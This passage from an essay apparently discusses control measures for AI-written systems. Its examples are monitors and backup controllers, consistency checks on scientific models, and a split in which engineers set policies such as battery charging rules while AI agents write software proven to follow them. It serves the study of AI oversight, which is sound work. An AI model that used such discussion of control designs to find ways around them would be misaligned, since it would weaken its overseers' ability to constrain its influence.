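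Ammann seems to expect this difficulty. For systems that control physical processes, she keeps the monitor and the backup controller. For scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, she suggests checking for consistency instead of correctness. This could reveal contradictions within a model, but a consistent model can still leave out ice storms.

The main difference between software and policies is that the exact result is easier to state for software. It is easy to say what a password checker or a program that unpacks files should do in every case, although writing a fast and secure one takes skill. For these tasks, the specification can be much simpler than the program and still leave almost no choice about behaviour. But saying what the battery should do at every moment of the year, in every kind of weather, requires having already chosen a policy.

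The private network avoids this problem because its control program takes the access policy as an input. People decide who may connect to what, and the AI writes only the software that carries out their decision. The battery's operator could divide the work the same way, with engineers writing the charging rules and AI agents writing software with a proof that it follows them. The proposer would then have almost no influence over what the battery does, but the operator would get only the policies that engineers can think of.
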